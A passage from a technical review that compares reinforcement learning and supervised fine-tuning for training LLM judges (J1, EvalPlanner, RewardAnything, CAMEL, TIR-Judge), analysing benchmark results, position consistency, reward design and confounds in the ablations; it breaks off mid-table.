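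The form of the rationale had a larger effect than its presence. Only SFT on rationales with free-form plans, which scored 86.8, beat answer-only SFT. SFT on rationales built around verification questions scored 84.8, and SFT on rationales whose plans were lists of criteria scored 83.9, no better than the untrained model.

Another experiment shows the value of fresh samples. One DPO round on 5,000 preference pairs scored 92.3 on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 scored 92.5. Two rounds that split the same 22,000 pairs, with the updated judge generating new judgments for the second, scored 93.9. The extra pairs added almost nothing until the judge generated new judgments for them. Some of the 1.4-point gain may come from a change of reference model, though. If the second round used the updated judge as its reference, as is common, the judge could also move further from its starting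 point.

### Results at 8B and 70B

The J1 paper reports results for both methods at 8B and 70B. Saha and colleagues trained only 70B EvalPlanner judges, so the 8B EvalPlanner results come from the J1 paper. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval scores are position-consistent accuracy. FollowBenchEval has 205 preference pairs that test whether a judge detects when a response breaks one of several explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

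| | 8B untrained | 8B EvalPlanner | 8B J1 | 70B untrained | 70B EvalPlanner | 70B J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, overall | 55.6 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| PPE, checkable answers only | 54.7 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
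| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Mean of the five benchmarks | 48.3 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

At 8B, J1 outscores EvalPlanner on every benchmark, by 5.7 points on average. At 70B, J1 leads by 1.8 points on average but scores slightly lower on RewardBench. EvalPlanner's offline training achieved 58 percent of J1's gain over the untrained model at 8B and 83 percent at 70B.

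At 70B, J1 only matched EvalPlanner on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their J1 model on that benchmark, while Saha and colleagues chose EvalPlanner checkpoints on 300 held-out training examples. This gave J1 an advantage, so the tie is less favourable to J1 than it looks.

The RM-Bench comparison at 70B may mix two measures. The EvalPlanner paper describes its RM-Bench scores as position-consistent accuracy, but the J1 paper describes its scores as accuracy with the responses in a random order. Yet both papers give 69.5 for the untrained Llama model and 82.1 for EvalPlanner. Either one description is wrong, or the J1 paper compares EvalPlanner's result on a strict measure with J1's on a looser one. In the second case, J1's 0.6-point lead would probably disappear if both were scored on the same measure.

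The base model matters more at 70B than the choice between offline and online training. Starting from Llama 3.3 instead of Llama 3.1 raised EvalPlanner's score from 50.9 to 56.6 on JudgeBench and from 56.6 to 65.4 on FollowBenchEval. The table uses the Llama 3.3 version, which is the right match for J1. Against the Llama 3.1 version, J1's lead on JudgeBench would be 9.1 points instead of 3.4.

J1's gains on PPE at 70B are mostly on questions with checkable answers. The paper's main results don't include a separate score for the human-preference part of PPE, but the overall scores imply 65 to 66 percent for the untrained model, EvalPlanner and J1, whether PPE's two parts are weighted equally or by size. Neither method seems to have made the 70B model noticeably better at predicting which answers people prefer, which might be expected because the training pairs contain no human preferences.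 At 8B, the implied score is higher for J1 (about 60 percent) than for EvalPlanner (about 56 percent).

General reasoning ability explains some of the PPE results too. DeepSeek's 8B version of Llama, fine-tuned on R1's reasoning but not on judging, scores 58.9 overall on PPE, close to J1's 59.8 and well above EvalPlanner. But it scores only 73.7 on RewardBench, so models do learn something from preference pairs that they don't learn from general reasoning data.

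### Does the prompt explain the difference?

J1's lead might come from its reasoning format, since EvalPlanner judges write a plan and then execute it, whereas J1 judges reason more freely. Whitehouse and colleagues checked this by training an 8B J1 judge with a plan-then-execute prompt modelled on EvalPlanner's.

| 8B judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Overall |
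|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | 54.3 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 | 56.2 |
| J1, plan then execute | 59.0 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 | 62.1 |
| J1, default prompt | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 61.9 |

With the EvalPlanner format, J1's overall lead is 5.9 points instead of 5.7, so the format doesn't explain the gap at 8B. The format could still interact with the training method, since free-form plans clearly helped SFT. The test also doesn't control for other differences. EvalPlanner starts with SFT, its DPO pairs don't train the plan directly, and it refreshes its judgments only once.

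### Why the gap is smaller at 70B

Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. On RewardBench, a judge with 93.8 percent accuracy has little room to improve, and some of the remaining errors may be mislabelled pairs. But JudgeBench and the checkable part of PPE leave plenty of room, and J1's advantage still shrinks there as a share of EvalPlanner's errors. On JudgeBench, J1 makes 17 percent fewer errors than EvalPlanner at 8B and 8 percent fewer at 70B. On the checkable part of PPE, it makes 14 percent fewer at 8B and 9 percent fewer at 70B.

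Another possible reason is that a weak model's correct verdicts are more often lucky. Suppose a judge knows the answer for a share $k$ of the preference pairs and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. The untrained 8B model is 54.7 percent accurate on the checkable part of PPE, which gives $k = 9.4$ percent. Guesses would then account for 83 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 52 percent for the 70B model. The training pairs are probably easier than PPE, which would lower both figures, but the 8B model would still have a larger share of lucky guesses among its correct verdicts.

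Lucky guesses are a problem for offline training because their rationales are treated as good examples and stay in a fixed training set. J1 starts with the same weak judgments, but its new samples contain fewer lucky guesses as the judge improves. This would fit EvalPlanner's results at 8B, where training lowered accuracy on the checkable part of PPE from 54.7 to 52.8 percent.

A simpler explanation is that EvalPlanner's training settings may not suit an 8B model. Saha and colleagues developed them for 70B models, with a learning rate of 5.5e-8 for DPO. If so, the 8B comparison exaggerates the benefit of online training, and the 70B comparison is the better guide. We can't tell which explanation is right from only two model sizes, based on different Llama releases.

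### More accuracy and more verdict flips

On the checkable part of PPE, EvalPlanner's 8B judge flips 25.7 percent of its verdicts when the responses swap places, compared with 36.8 percent for J1's. J1's judge still has slightly higher position-consistent accuracy. A third judge, trained with a reward for consistency, does better than J1's on both measures.

The results are easier to understand with a third column showing the share of pairs a judge gets wrong in both orders. If every output contains a verdict, a judge is either right in both orders, wrong in both orders, or changes its verdict when the order is swapped. The third column is therefore 100% minus the shares for the other two outcomes.

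| 8B judge | Right in both orders (%) | Flips (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) | Right when consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | 37.3 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 50 |
| J1 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 62 |
| J1, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 62 |

EvalPlanner gives the same verdict in both orders on 74 percent of the pairs, but only half of those verdicts are right, which is no better than chance. Its consistency comes from preferring the same response for reasons unrelated to correctness. The share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders is 13 percentage points lower for J1. About 11 of those points became flips, where the verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, and 2 became correct verdicts in both orders. Ordinary accuracy counts a flip as half right and a consistent error as fully wrong, so accuracy and flips can rise together. Flip rates are therefore a poor measure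 of a judge's quality unless they are reported with position-consistent accuracy.

The consistency reward gives a judgment 1 point only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p_1$ in one order and $p_2$ in the other, and training pairs one sampled judgment from each. Before GRPO's normalisation, the expected reward and its gradient are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p_1 p_2 \qquad \nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = p_2 \nabla p_1 + p_1 \nabla p_2$$

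With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the update puts a weight of 0.9 on improving the weaker order and 0.3 on the stronger one. An ordinary verdict reward would weight both equally. The drawback is that rewards become rarer, since only 27 percent of paired samples would earn one in this example, and none would if the judge always picked the first response.

At 8B, the consistency reward cut flips, where the verdict changes with the order of the responses, by 8.1 points. On net, 4.8 of those points became correct verdicts in both orders and 3.3 became wrong verdicts in both. So the reward mostly made verdicts more consistent, and about 60 percent of the newly consistent ones were correct. Ordinary accuracy, estimated as the share right in both orders plus half the flips, rose only from 57.5 to 58.3 percent. The same estimate for EvalPlanner is 50.2 percent. The move to online training therefore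 accounts for nearly all of J1's gain in accuracy over EvalPlanner, and the consistency reward accounts for most of the gain in position-consistent accuracy.

An offline method could also use a consistency criterion. EvalPlanner already samples judgments in both orders, so it could have kept only the preference pairs or judgments that passed in both. Without a test of that variant, the 43.9 percent shouldn't count as a benefit of RL alone.

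Another way to remove order effects is to have the judge score each response in its own prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such judges on the same preference pairs, rewarding them when the better response got the higher score. The table shows results on the checkable part of PPE for their larger judges, including one trained on both paired and single responses.

| Judge | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pairwise: flips | Separate scores: right | Separate scores: ties |
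|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 70B | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| J1, Qwen 32B | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| J1, Qwen 32B, both formats | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Scoring each response separately raised strict accuracy by about four points, nearly as much as the consistency reward did at 8B, but these judges aren't necessarily better at telling good responses from bad ones. With ties broken at random, the 70B judge would be right on about 71.9 percent of the pairs, slightly below the pairwise judge's average of 72.6 percent over the two orders. In the pairwise setting, training on both formats raised position-consistent accuracy by 1.8 points and flips by 2.5 points, the same pattern as with EvalPlanner and J1.

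### Two rewards that should train the same judge

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8B judge with a negative reward for wrong verdicts. They conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best and that negative rewards make the judge slightly worse. But if GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group, rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the negative reward should make no difference.

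The paper doesn't show whether that condition holds. It names the training library, verl, but doesn't give the size of the negative reward or explain how the advantages were normalised. Without the division, rewards of +1 and −1 would double the advantages. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so the main effect would be to halve the relative weight of the KL penalty. The difference could be larger if outputs without a usable verdict got 0 under both schemes, because they would score the same as wrong verdicts when those get 0 but higher when those get −1.

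Unless such outputs were common, the two runs nearly amount to training the same judge twice, so the differences between them give a rough idea of the noise between training runs.

| | Negative reward minus default, 8B | J1 minus EvalPlanner, 8B | J1 minus EvalPlanner, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, overall | −0.2 | +5.5 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench | −0.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | −2.6 | +5.3 | +0.6 |
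| JudgeBench | +2.9 | +11.8 | +3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | −6.3 | +3.0 | +3.9 |

The largest change is the drop on FollowBenchEval from 48.3 to 42.0, but with 205 preference pairs, that is a drop from 99 correct to 86. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 60 of the pairs, the 95 percent margin from chance alone is about 15 pairs in either direction, so chance could explain a difference of 13. J1 leads EvalPlanner on this benchmark by six pairs at 8B and eight at 70B, which is weak evidence for online training.

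The choice of test items less convincingly explains the 2.6-point change on RM-Bench, which has about 4,000 samples. The two judges probably differ there, because GRPO samples different judgments in each run and small differences can build up during training. RewardBench may understate this variation, since choosing checkpoints by their RewardBench scores tends to make the reported scores more alike.

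Judged against the difference between the two reward schemes, J1's 8B leads on PPE and JudgeBench are far too large to be noise, and its RM-Bench lead is about twice that difference. At 70B, only the PPE lead clearly exceeds it. But one repeated run at 8B is a crude estimate of the noise at 70B, and a few more seeds for each method would give a much better one.

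## RewardAnything and CAMEL: swapping the training objective

J1 and EvalPlanner differ in several ways besides online and offline training. A more direct test keeps one pipeline and replaces GRPO with SFT. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) did this with a judge that ranks a list of responses, and the SFT judge scored 19.6 points lower. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2026) trained judges to output only a verdict, and running GRPO after SFT raised the average score by 3.2 points. CAMEL's supervised judge learned from verdicts without rationales, and RewardAnything's probably learned from scores and rankings alone.

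### Ranking a list under a stated principle

People can disagree about which response is better because they value different things, and most preference data sets don't record what the annotators valued. The RewardAnything judge therefore receives a principle in plain language along with the prompt and the responses. In one example, the principle asks for gentle teasing, and the user wants the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The judge gives 5 out of 5 to a playful answer that warns against theft, 4 to a playful one that suggests legal alternatives, 2 to one that lists the tools to use, and 1 to a serious refusal because it has no humour. In a data set about harmlessness, the refusal would probably rank much higher.

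The judge starts from Qwen3-8B and writes its reasoning, a score for every response and a ranking in a single output. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 lists of responses with 150 principles. The lists contain 173,000 preference pairs, or about 43 per list, which implies roughly ten responses in each. Four language models scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm combined their judgments into a consensus ranking. Their test set, RABench, has 1,002 lists and uses 50 other principles. The same four models produced its labels, but human annotators checked them. Accuracy on RABench is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order.

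A reward for getting the whole ranking right would give almost no training signal. Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible orders, so nearly every sampled ranking would contain a mistake and earn 0. Yu and colleagues give partial credit instead. Format makes up 15 percent of the reward, including a bonus for substantial reasoning. Accuracy makes up the other 85 percent and combines four measures:

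- a penalty for each pair in the wrong order, which grows with the gap between the true scores
- the match between the judge's scores and the true scores in mean and spread
- partial credit for scores close to the true ones
- agreement between the rankings, both overall (Kendall's τ) and on the best responses

Suppose the true scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The rankings B-A-C and A-C-B each have one of three pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is 1/3 for both. If the penalty equals the gap in true scores, B-A-C loses 3 points and A-C-B loses only 1. GRPO can then favour A-C-B, whereas a reward for exact rankings would give both the same low score.

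### What the SFT ablation changed

The table gives RABench accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything (GRPO) | 81.6 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| SFT instead of GRPO | 59.0 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 62.3 |
| GRPO without principles | 71.4 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| GRPO on pairs instead of lists | 74.4 | 69.6 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
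| GRPO, reward for exact matches only | 79.1 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| GRPO, no format reward | 79.3 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| RewardAnything, reasoning off at test time | 74.8 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 65.3 | 73.9 |

Replacing GRPO with SFT lowered accuracy more than any other change and left the judge 9.0 points below the untrained model. Yu and colleagues suggest that SFT alone tends to overfit and memorise, while GRPO generalises better, but they don't say what text the SFT judge trained on. Their training data include scores and rankings but no rationales, so the SFT judge probably learned to output scores without reasoning. If so, the ablation has the same confound as JudgeLRM, where only the RL judge reasoned before scoring.

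Turning off the RL judge's reasoning at test time gives a rough estimate of how much the reasoning matters. Accuracy falls by 8.0 points to 73.9, which is still 11.6 points above the SFT judge. By that estimate, reasoning accounts for about two fifths of the gap and the training objective for the rest. But the RL judge was trained to reason before scoring. A judge trained by GRPO to score directly would probably do better than 73.9, so the objective's share may be larger.

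Losing the ability to reason might also explain why the SFT judge scored below the untrained model, which does reason. If the untrained model also lost 8 points without reasoning, it would score about 63, almost the same as the SFT judge. The scores by category don't fit this explanation well, though. Without reasoning, the RL judge loses 14.3 points in maths but only 7 or 8 in the other categories. The SFT judge trails the untrained model by 12.7 points in chat and 11.3 in safety, but by only 6.2 in maths. SFT therefore probably did other damage too.

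Overfitting is plausible, since 150 principles are not many to learn from. Poor training settings may also be to blame, as Yu and colleagues list settings for GRPO but not for SFT. Testing the SFT judge on the training principles would help distinguish the two, because a judge that had memorised its data should do well on them. The SFT judge's low score is also surprising because the same four models labelled the training and test lists, which should favour imitation. In JudgeLRM, SFT came closest to RL when GPT-4 had labelled both sets.

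Partial credit explains little of the gap between GRPO and SFT. The SFT loss gives no credit for near misses. If the true score is 5, the loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to 5, not on whether its next choice is 4 or 1. But when GRPO rewarded only exact matches, it scored 3.7 points lower and still beat SFT by 15.9.

Most generative judges compare two responses, and GRPO helped much less in that format. The judge trained on pairs scored 1.9 points above the untrained model. Yu and colleagues didn't train an SFT judge on pairs, so the 19.6-point gap is weak evidence of how GRPO and SFT would compare in that format.

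### CAMEL's confidence gate and forced first verdicts

CAMEL addresses the cost of reasoning about every pair. It starts from Qwen3-14B and uses the same three preference collections as RM-R1. The judge gives an immediate verdict, and its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

$$c(x) = \left|\log P_\theta(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P_\theta(\text{B} \mid x)\right|$$

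If $c(x)$ is at least 5, the judge keeps the verdict and stops. Otherwise it writes a reflection comparing the responses again, then gives a final verdict. At a gap of 5, the judge gives its choice about 148 times the probability of the alternative, or 99.3 percent versus 0.7 percent. Its actual error rate is much higher than 0.7 percent.

| Benchmark | Verdicts kept without reflection (%) | Errors among these (%) | First-verdict errors among the rest (%) |
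|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7 | 12.5 | 37.3 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9 | 22.9 | 42.9 |

The judge is overconfident, but the gate still directs reflection to the pairs where errors are most common. On RM-Bench, though, reflection would have corrected 385 of the 877 confident mistakes that the gate skipped.

Zhu and colleagues train the judge by SFT and then by GRPO. A judge whose first verdict is right 76 percent of the time could earn that much reward during GRPO by always repeating it. To prevent this, they include every preference pair twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B, so that repeating the first verdict is right exactly half the time. Only the final verdict determines the reward, and the update applies only to the reflection and the final verdict. When some samples in a group change the verdict, GRPO reinforces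 the change if the forced verdict was wrong and discourages it if it was right.

### GRPO and SFT on bare verdicts

For their ablation, Zhu and colleagues used a verdict-only prompt. They trained the SFT judge on the correct verdict. To make the GRPO judge, they trained the SFT judge for one more epoch with rewards of +1 and −1, but without forced first verdicts. For GRPO, they sampled twice as many outputs per pair as for CAMEL, to make up for CAMEL's two copies of each pair. They then tested both judges with and without reflection, although they had trained neither to reflect.

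| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-14B | 81.9 | 71.1 | 62.6 | 71.9 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 83.3 | 73.2 | 65.0 | 73.8 |
| SFT | 90.6 | 72.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| SFT, with reflection | 90.5 | 72.7 | 66.1 | 76.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 79.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO, with reflection | 90.0 | 84.0 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
| CAMEL, first verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
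| CAMEL, confidence gate | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, reflection on every pair | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Subtracting the SFT scores from the GRPO scores gives the effect of the GRPO stage.

| GRPO minus SFT | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection off | +0.6 | +10.8 | −1.9 | +3.2 |
| Reflection on | −0.5 | +11.3 | +8.1 | +6.3 |

With reflection off, GRPO's entire average gain comes from RM-Bench. SFT had previously raised the score on that benchmark by only 1.6 points, compared with 8.7 on RewardBench.

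The size of the RM-Bench gain is surprising. Both judges are supposed to output only a verdict, and in that case the two objectives are almost the same, so the judges should score similarly unless they differ in some other way.

The GRPO judge also trained for an extra epoch on the same pairs. A second epoch of SFT would have controlled for this, but it probably wouldn't have produced a gain this large. In the RM-R1 experiments, even a much larger training set barely raised the RM-Bench score of answer-only SFT.

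The weighting of pairs could also matter, since SFT puts more weight than GRPO on pairs where the judge confidently contradicts the label. If many of those labels are wrong or reflect a preference for attractive formatting, SFT would teach the judge the same errors or bias, which would lower its RM-Bench score. But GRPO started from the SFT judge, so it would have had to correct these problems as well as avoid adding to them.

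The GRPO judge may also have written more than a verdict. Qwen3 models reason before answering by default, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they turned this off for the ablation. If GRPO sampled and rewarded this reasoning, the comparison is between a judge that reasons and one that doesn't. The GRPO judge's 83.5 on RM-Bench is close to CAMEL's score with reflection on every pair, which fits this explanation. But reflection added 11.3 points to the GRPO judge's JudgeBench score, and a judge that already reasoned should have gained less. The average length of the GRPO judge's outputs would probably show whether it reasoned.

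The larger gain from GRPO with reflection on is also hard to explain, because rewarding bare verdicts doesn't train a judge to reflect. Reflection raised the SFT judge's average by only 0.4 points, perhaps because SFT made it too confident in its first verdict to revise it. Reflection raised the GRPO judge's average by 3.5 points, entirely because of a higher JudgeBench score.

The error counts imply that Zhu and colleagues used about 620 JudgeBench pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of just under four points. The 1.9-point loss could easily be chance, while the 8.1-point gain probably isn't. CAMEL's scores also differ between the paper's appendix and its main results. At the same confidence threshold of 5, it scores 94.2, 84.9 and 67.1 on the three benchmarks in the appendix, compared with 92.4, 81.9 and 69.1 in the main results. If the same method can differ by up to 3 points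 without explanation, only the RM-Bench gains and the JudgeBench gain with reflection are large enough to take seriously.

The ablation doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that the forced first verdicts are crucial. With reflection on every pair, CAMEL averages 82.9 and the GRPO judge without forced verdicts averages 82.7. CAMEL is 2.8 points better on RewardBench, about equal on RM-Bench and 2.6 points worse on JudgeBench.

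### When RL alone makes the judge worse

In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biomedical tasks: untrained, SFT only, GRPO only, and SFT followed by GRPO. They created preference pairs by altering answers from medical benchmarks, so each label comes from a formula instead of an opinion. In one pair, both responses list the inputs for a kidney-function calculation, but one gives the correct body weight of 52.35 kg and the other gives 52.7 kg, which changes the result from 35.33 to 35.57 mL per minute.

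The SFT judge trained on about 48,000 judgments written by Claude Opus 4.6, all of which agreed with the labels. The GRPO judge trained with J1's recipe on about 27,000 pairs from the same source. SFT followed by GRPO gave the highest average accuracy, 81 percent. GRPO alone scored 6 points below the untrained model. The combination helped most on extracting details of clinical trials and on medical calculations, where it raised accuracy from 75 to 84 percent. It added only 2 points on exam-style questions.

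De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that RL for biomedical judges needs the domain knowledge that SFT provides. The judge may well have learned from the teacher's judgments which small differences matter, which a verdict reward can't teach directly. But this doesn't explain why GRPO made the model worse on new pairs of the same kind it had trained on. Whitehouse and colleagues greatly improved the same Llama model by a similar method without any SFT.

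The training setup may partly explain the result. De Oliveira and colleagues kept J1's learning rate but trained only a small set of add-on weights, which usually need a higher rate. A rate that is too low would explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. They also tried Qwen models but left out the results because many outputs didn't follow the required format with their training software. Formatting errors can explain only part of the Llama result, since an average of 3.6 percent of the GRPO judge's responses were invalid. The experiment shows that cold-start GRPO can fail with a recipe that worked elsewhere, but not that it will usually fail on medical tasks.

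### A near tie on general benchmarks

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO on resistance to misleading cues. Its benchmark takes pairs of responses and adds cues such as a more confident tone in the worse response or a claim that most people prefer it. Bias sensitivity is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cues are added. For the general benchmarks, the table reports position-consistent accuracy. All the judges start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

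| Training | Bias sensitivity | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| SFT on a small set of rationales | 26.4 | 68.8 | 41.4 | 62.3 | 49.9 |
| GRPO, pairs with misleading cues | 12.7 | 76.2 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, pairs with misleading cues | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, ordinary pairs | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
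| SFT on a larger set (OffsetBias) | 20.5 | 77.4 | 51.4 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

GRPO alone halves bias sensitivity compared with SFT on the small set and scores about five points higher on average on the general benchmarks, although SFT scores higher on RMB. The comparison is unfair to SFT because the SFT judge had little chance to change during training. The small set has about 1,200 rationales written by GPT-4o, and with the listed batch size and eight GPUs, one epoch gives only 19 updates at a low learning rate.

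The OffsetBias judge is a stronger supervised baseline. Its training set combines ordinary preference pairs with pairs whose worse response looks attractive but contains a critical error. Compared with SFT followed by GRPO on ordinary pairs, it has almost the same bias sensitivity and scores 0.8 points lower on average on the general benchmarks. It beats the most robust GRPO judge on JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench, but not on RewardBench. The two methods used different pairs, so these results don't establish that they are equally good. In GRPO's favour, it reached almost the same bias sensitivity without the specially built pairs.

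The choice of training pairs strongly affected robustness. In the runs with SFT followed by GRPO, adding pairs with misleading cues lowered bias sensitivity from 20.7 to 10.8 percent. A full SFT run on the same pairs would show how much of this improvement requires RL.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison outside judging. It trains Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task with either GRPO or rejection-sampled SFT, using the same prompts and answer checker. With equal numbers of sampled answers, GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on prompts of mixed difficulty. On a curated set of prompts, it led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of SFT with fresh samples narrowed that gap by only 3.2 points. The experiment used three seeds per arm and hypotheses fixed in advance, but it covers only one synthetic task, in which lucky guesses are probably rarer than in judging.

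## UnifiedReward-Think and TIR-Judge: what reinforcement learning adds after a supervised stage

Many generative judges are trained with SFT and then RL. The gain from RL then depends on what the judge had already learned, and RL alone might have taught it what it learned from SFT. UnifiedReward-Think, which judges images and video, and TIR-Judge, which runs code while it reasons, both combine SFT with RL. TIR-Judge better tests whether RL needs a supervised start, because its two versions share preference data and differ mainly in who wrote the supervised examples.

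### RL on the pairs the judge got wrong

UnifiedReward-Think comes from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The training has three stages:

1. The judge learns the format and structure of a rationale from GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of preferences about generated images.
2. The judge evaluates a large set of preference data covering many vision tasks, and its correct judgments become the training text for rejection-sampled SFT.
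3. GRPO trains the judge on the examples it got wrong.

This is a sensible way to use an RL budget, but it makes the stages hard to compare. Suppose that, out of 100 preference pairs, the judge always gets 70 right, gets 20 right half the time, and always gets 10 wrong, perhaps because they are mislabeled. If it judges each pair once, the pairs divide roughly as follows.

| How often the judge is right | Pairs sent to SFT | Pairs sent to GRPO |
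|---|---|---|
| Always | 70 | 0 |
| Half the time | 10 | 10 |
| Never | 0 | 10 |

SFT trains mostly on pairs that the judge already judged correctly. GRPO trains on 20 pairs, and the judge's verdicts vary enough on 10 of them to give a strong training signal. A random sample of 20 pairs would contain only four such pairs. GRPO could therefore improve the judge more per pair than SFT even if the two objectives were equally good.

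Accuracy on the selected errors is misleading too. In this example, the judge would get about five of the 20 right on a second attempt without any training, because some of its errors were due to chance.

A fair control would run SFT on the same 20 pairs. The judge could write several more judgments of each pair and train on the correct ones. It would usually produce a correct judgment within two or three attempts on pairs it gets right half the time. Alternatively, the experiment could split the pairs between the stages at random.

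*RightDiff* (2026) also uses different data for the two stages, with 50,000 comparisons for SFT and 5,000 "boundary comparisons" for RL, so a before-and-after score has the same problem. *CE-RM* (2026) instead reuses its roughly 2,200 supervised examples in RL. Each supervised example contains only one of the two responses and its evaluation, so that the judge isn't shown which response people preferred.

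### GRPO without written reasoning

If RL works by finding better rationales, GRPO on the verdict alone should gain much less than full GRPO. If verdict-only GRPO gains about as much, the benefit comes from extra training on the labels.

Training on pairs that were previously misjudged puts the verdict-only variant at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a judge that answers immediately is right about a difficult pair 1 percent of the time. The probability that eight samples include at least one correct verdict is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8 percent, so GRPO usually has no correct verdict to reinforce. If writing a rationale first raises the judge's chance of being right to 20 percent, that probability rises to $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83 percent.

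A large gap between GRPO with and without reasoning on this kind of data would be evidence that reasoning contributes to the gain, but it would probably overstate how much reasoning helps on ordinary pairs. Verdict-only SFT doesn't have the same difficulty, because its gradient is largest on confident errors, so it would be a useful third arm.

### TIR-Judge: a judge that runs code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges, called TIR-Judge, that can write Python, read the output and continue reasoning. In one test pair, the user asks for a letter to a friend in all capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge counts 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, finds lower-case text in the second, and picks the first. Qwen3-8B without this training counts without running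 code and gets 23 and 20. It then picks the second response for having more Os, although its own count gave that response fewer.

The judges start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B and train on about 26,000 examples covering chat, safety, mathematics, code and instruction following. The RL method is DAPO's variant of GRPO, with eight judgments per example. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict if the format is right and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, 0.1 for any other correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong one. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, any use of code counts as a format failure.

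This reward can teach much of what a supervised start usually teaches. Suppose four of eight judgments are correct and clean, two are correct but contain faulty code, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.476, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{clean}} \approx +1.00 \qquad A_{\text{faulty}} \approx -0.89 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} \approx -1.10$$

RL discourages a correct verdict with faulty code almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. It can therefore correct the judge's coding habits without examples from a teacher, provided the judge sometimes writes working code.

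### Two sources of supervised examples

TIR-Judge-Distill starts with SFT on about 10,000 correct judgments written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, with code, and then goes through RL. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. Xu and colleagues describe Zero as trained purely with iterative RL, but it also goes through supervised training:

1. RL trains the original Qwen model directly.
2. The resulting judge writes four judgments per prompt. Those with the right verdict, correct format and working code are kept, at most one per prompt, with a preference for short ones.
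3. SFT trains the original Qwen model on these judgments.
4. RL trains the fine-tuned model.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Since SFT restarts from the original model each time, the final Zero judge has had one supervised stage and one RL stage, like Distill. The main difference is that Zero's supervised examples came from an earlier RL-trained judge, while Distill's came from Gemini. Comparing Zero with Distill therefore tests the source of the supervised examples more than it tests RL with and without SFT.

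The table gives accuracy in percent when the judges compare several responses in one prompt. The untrained models reason without code.

| Benchmark | 4B untrained | 4B Distill | 4B Zero | 8B untrained | 8B Distill | 8B Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
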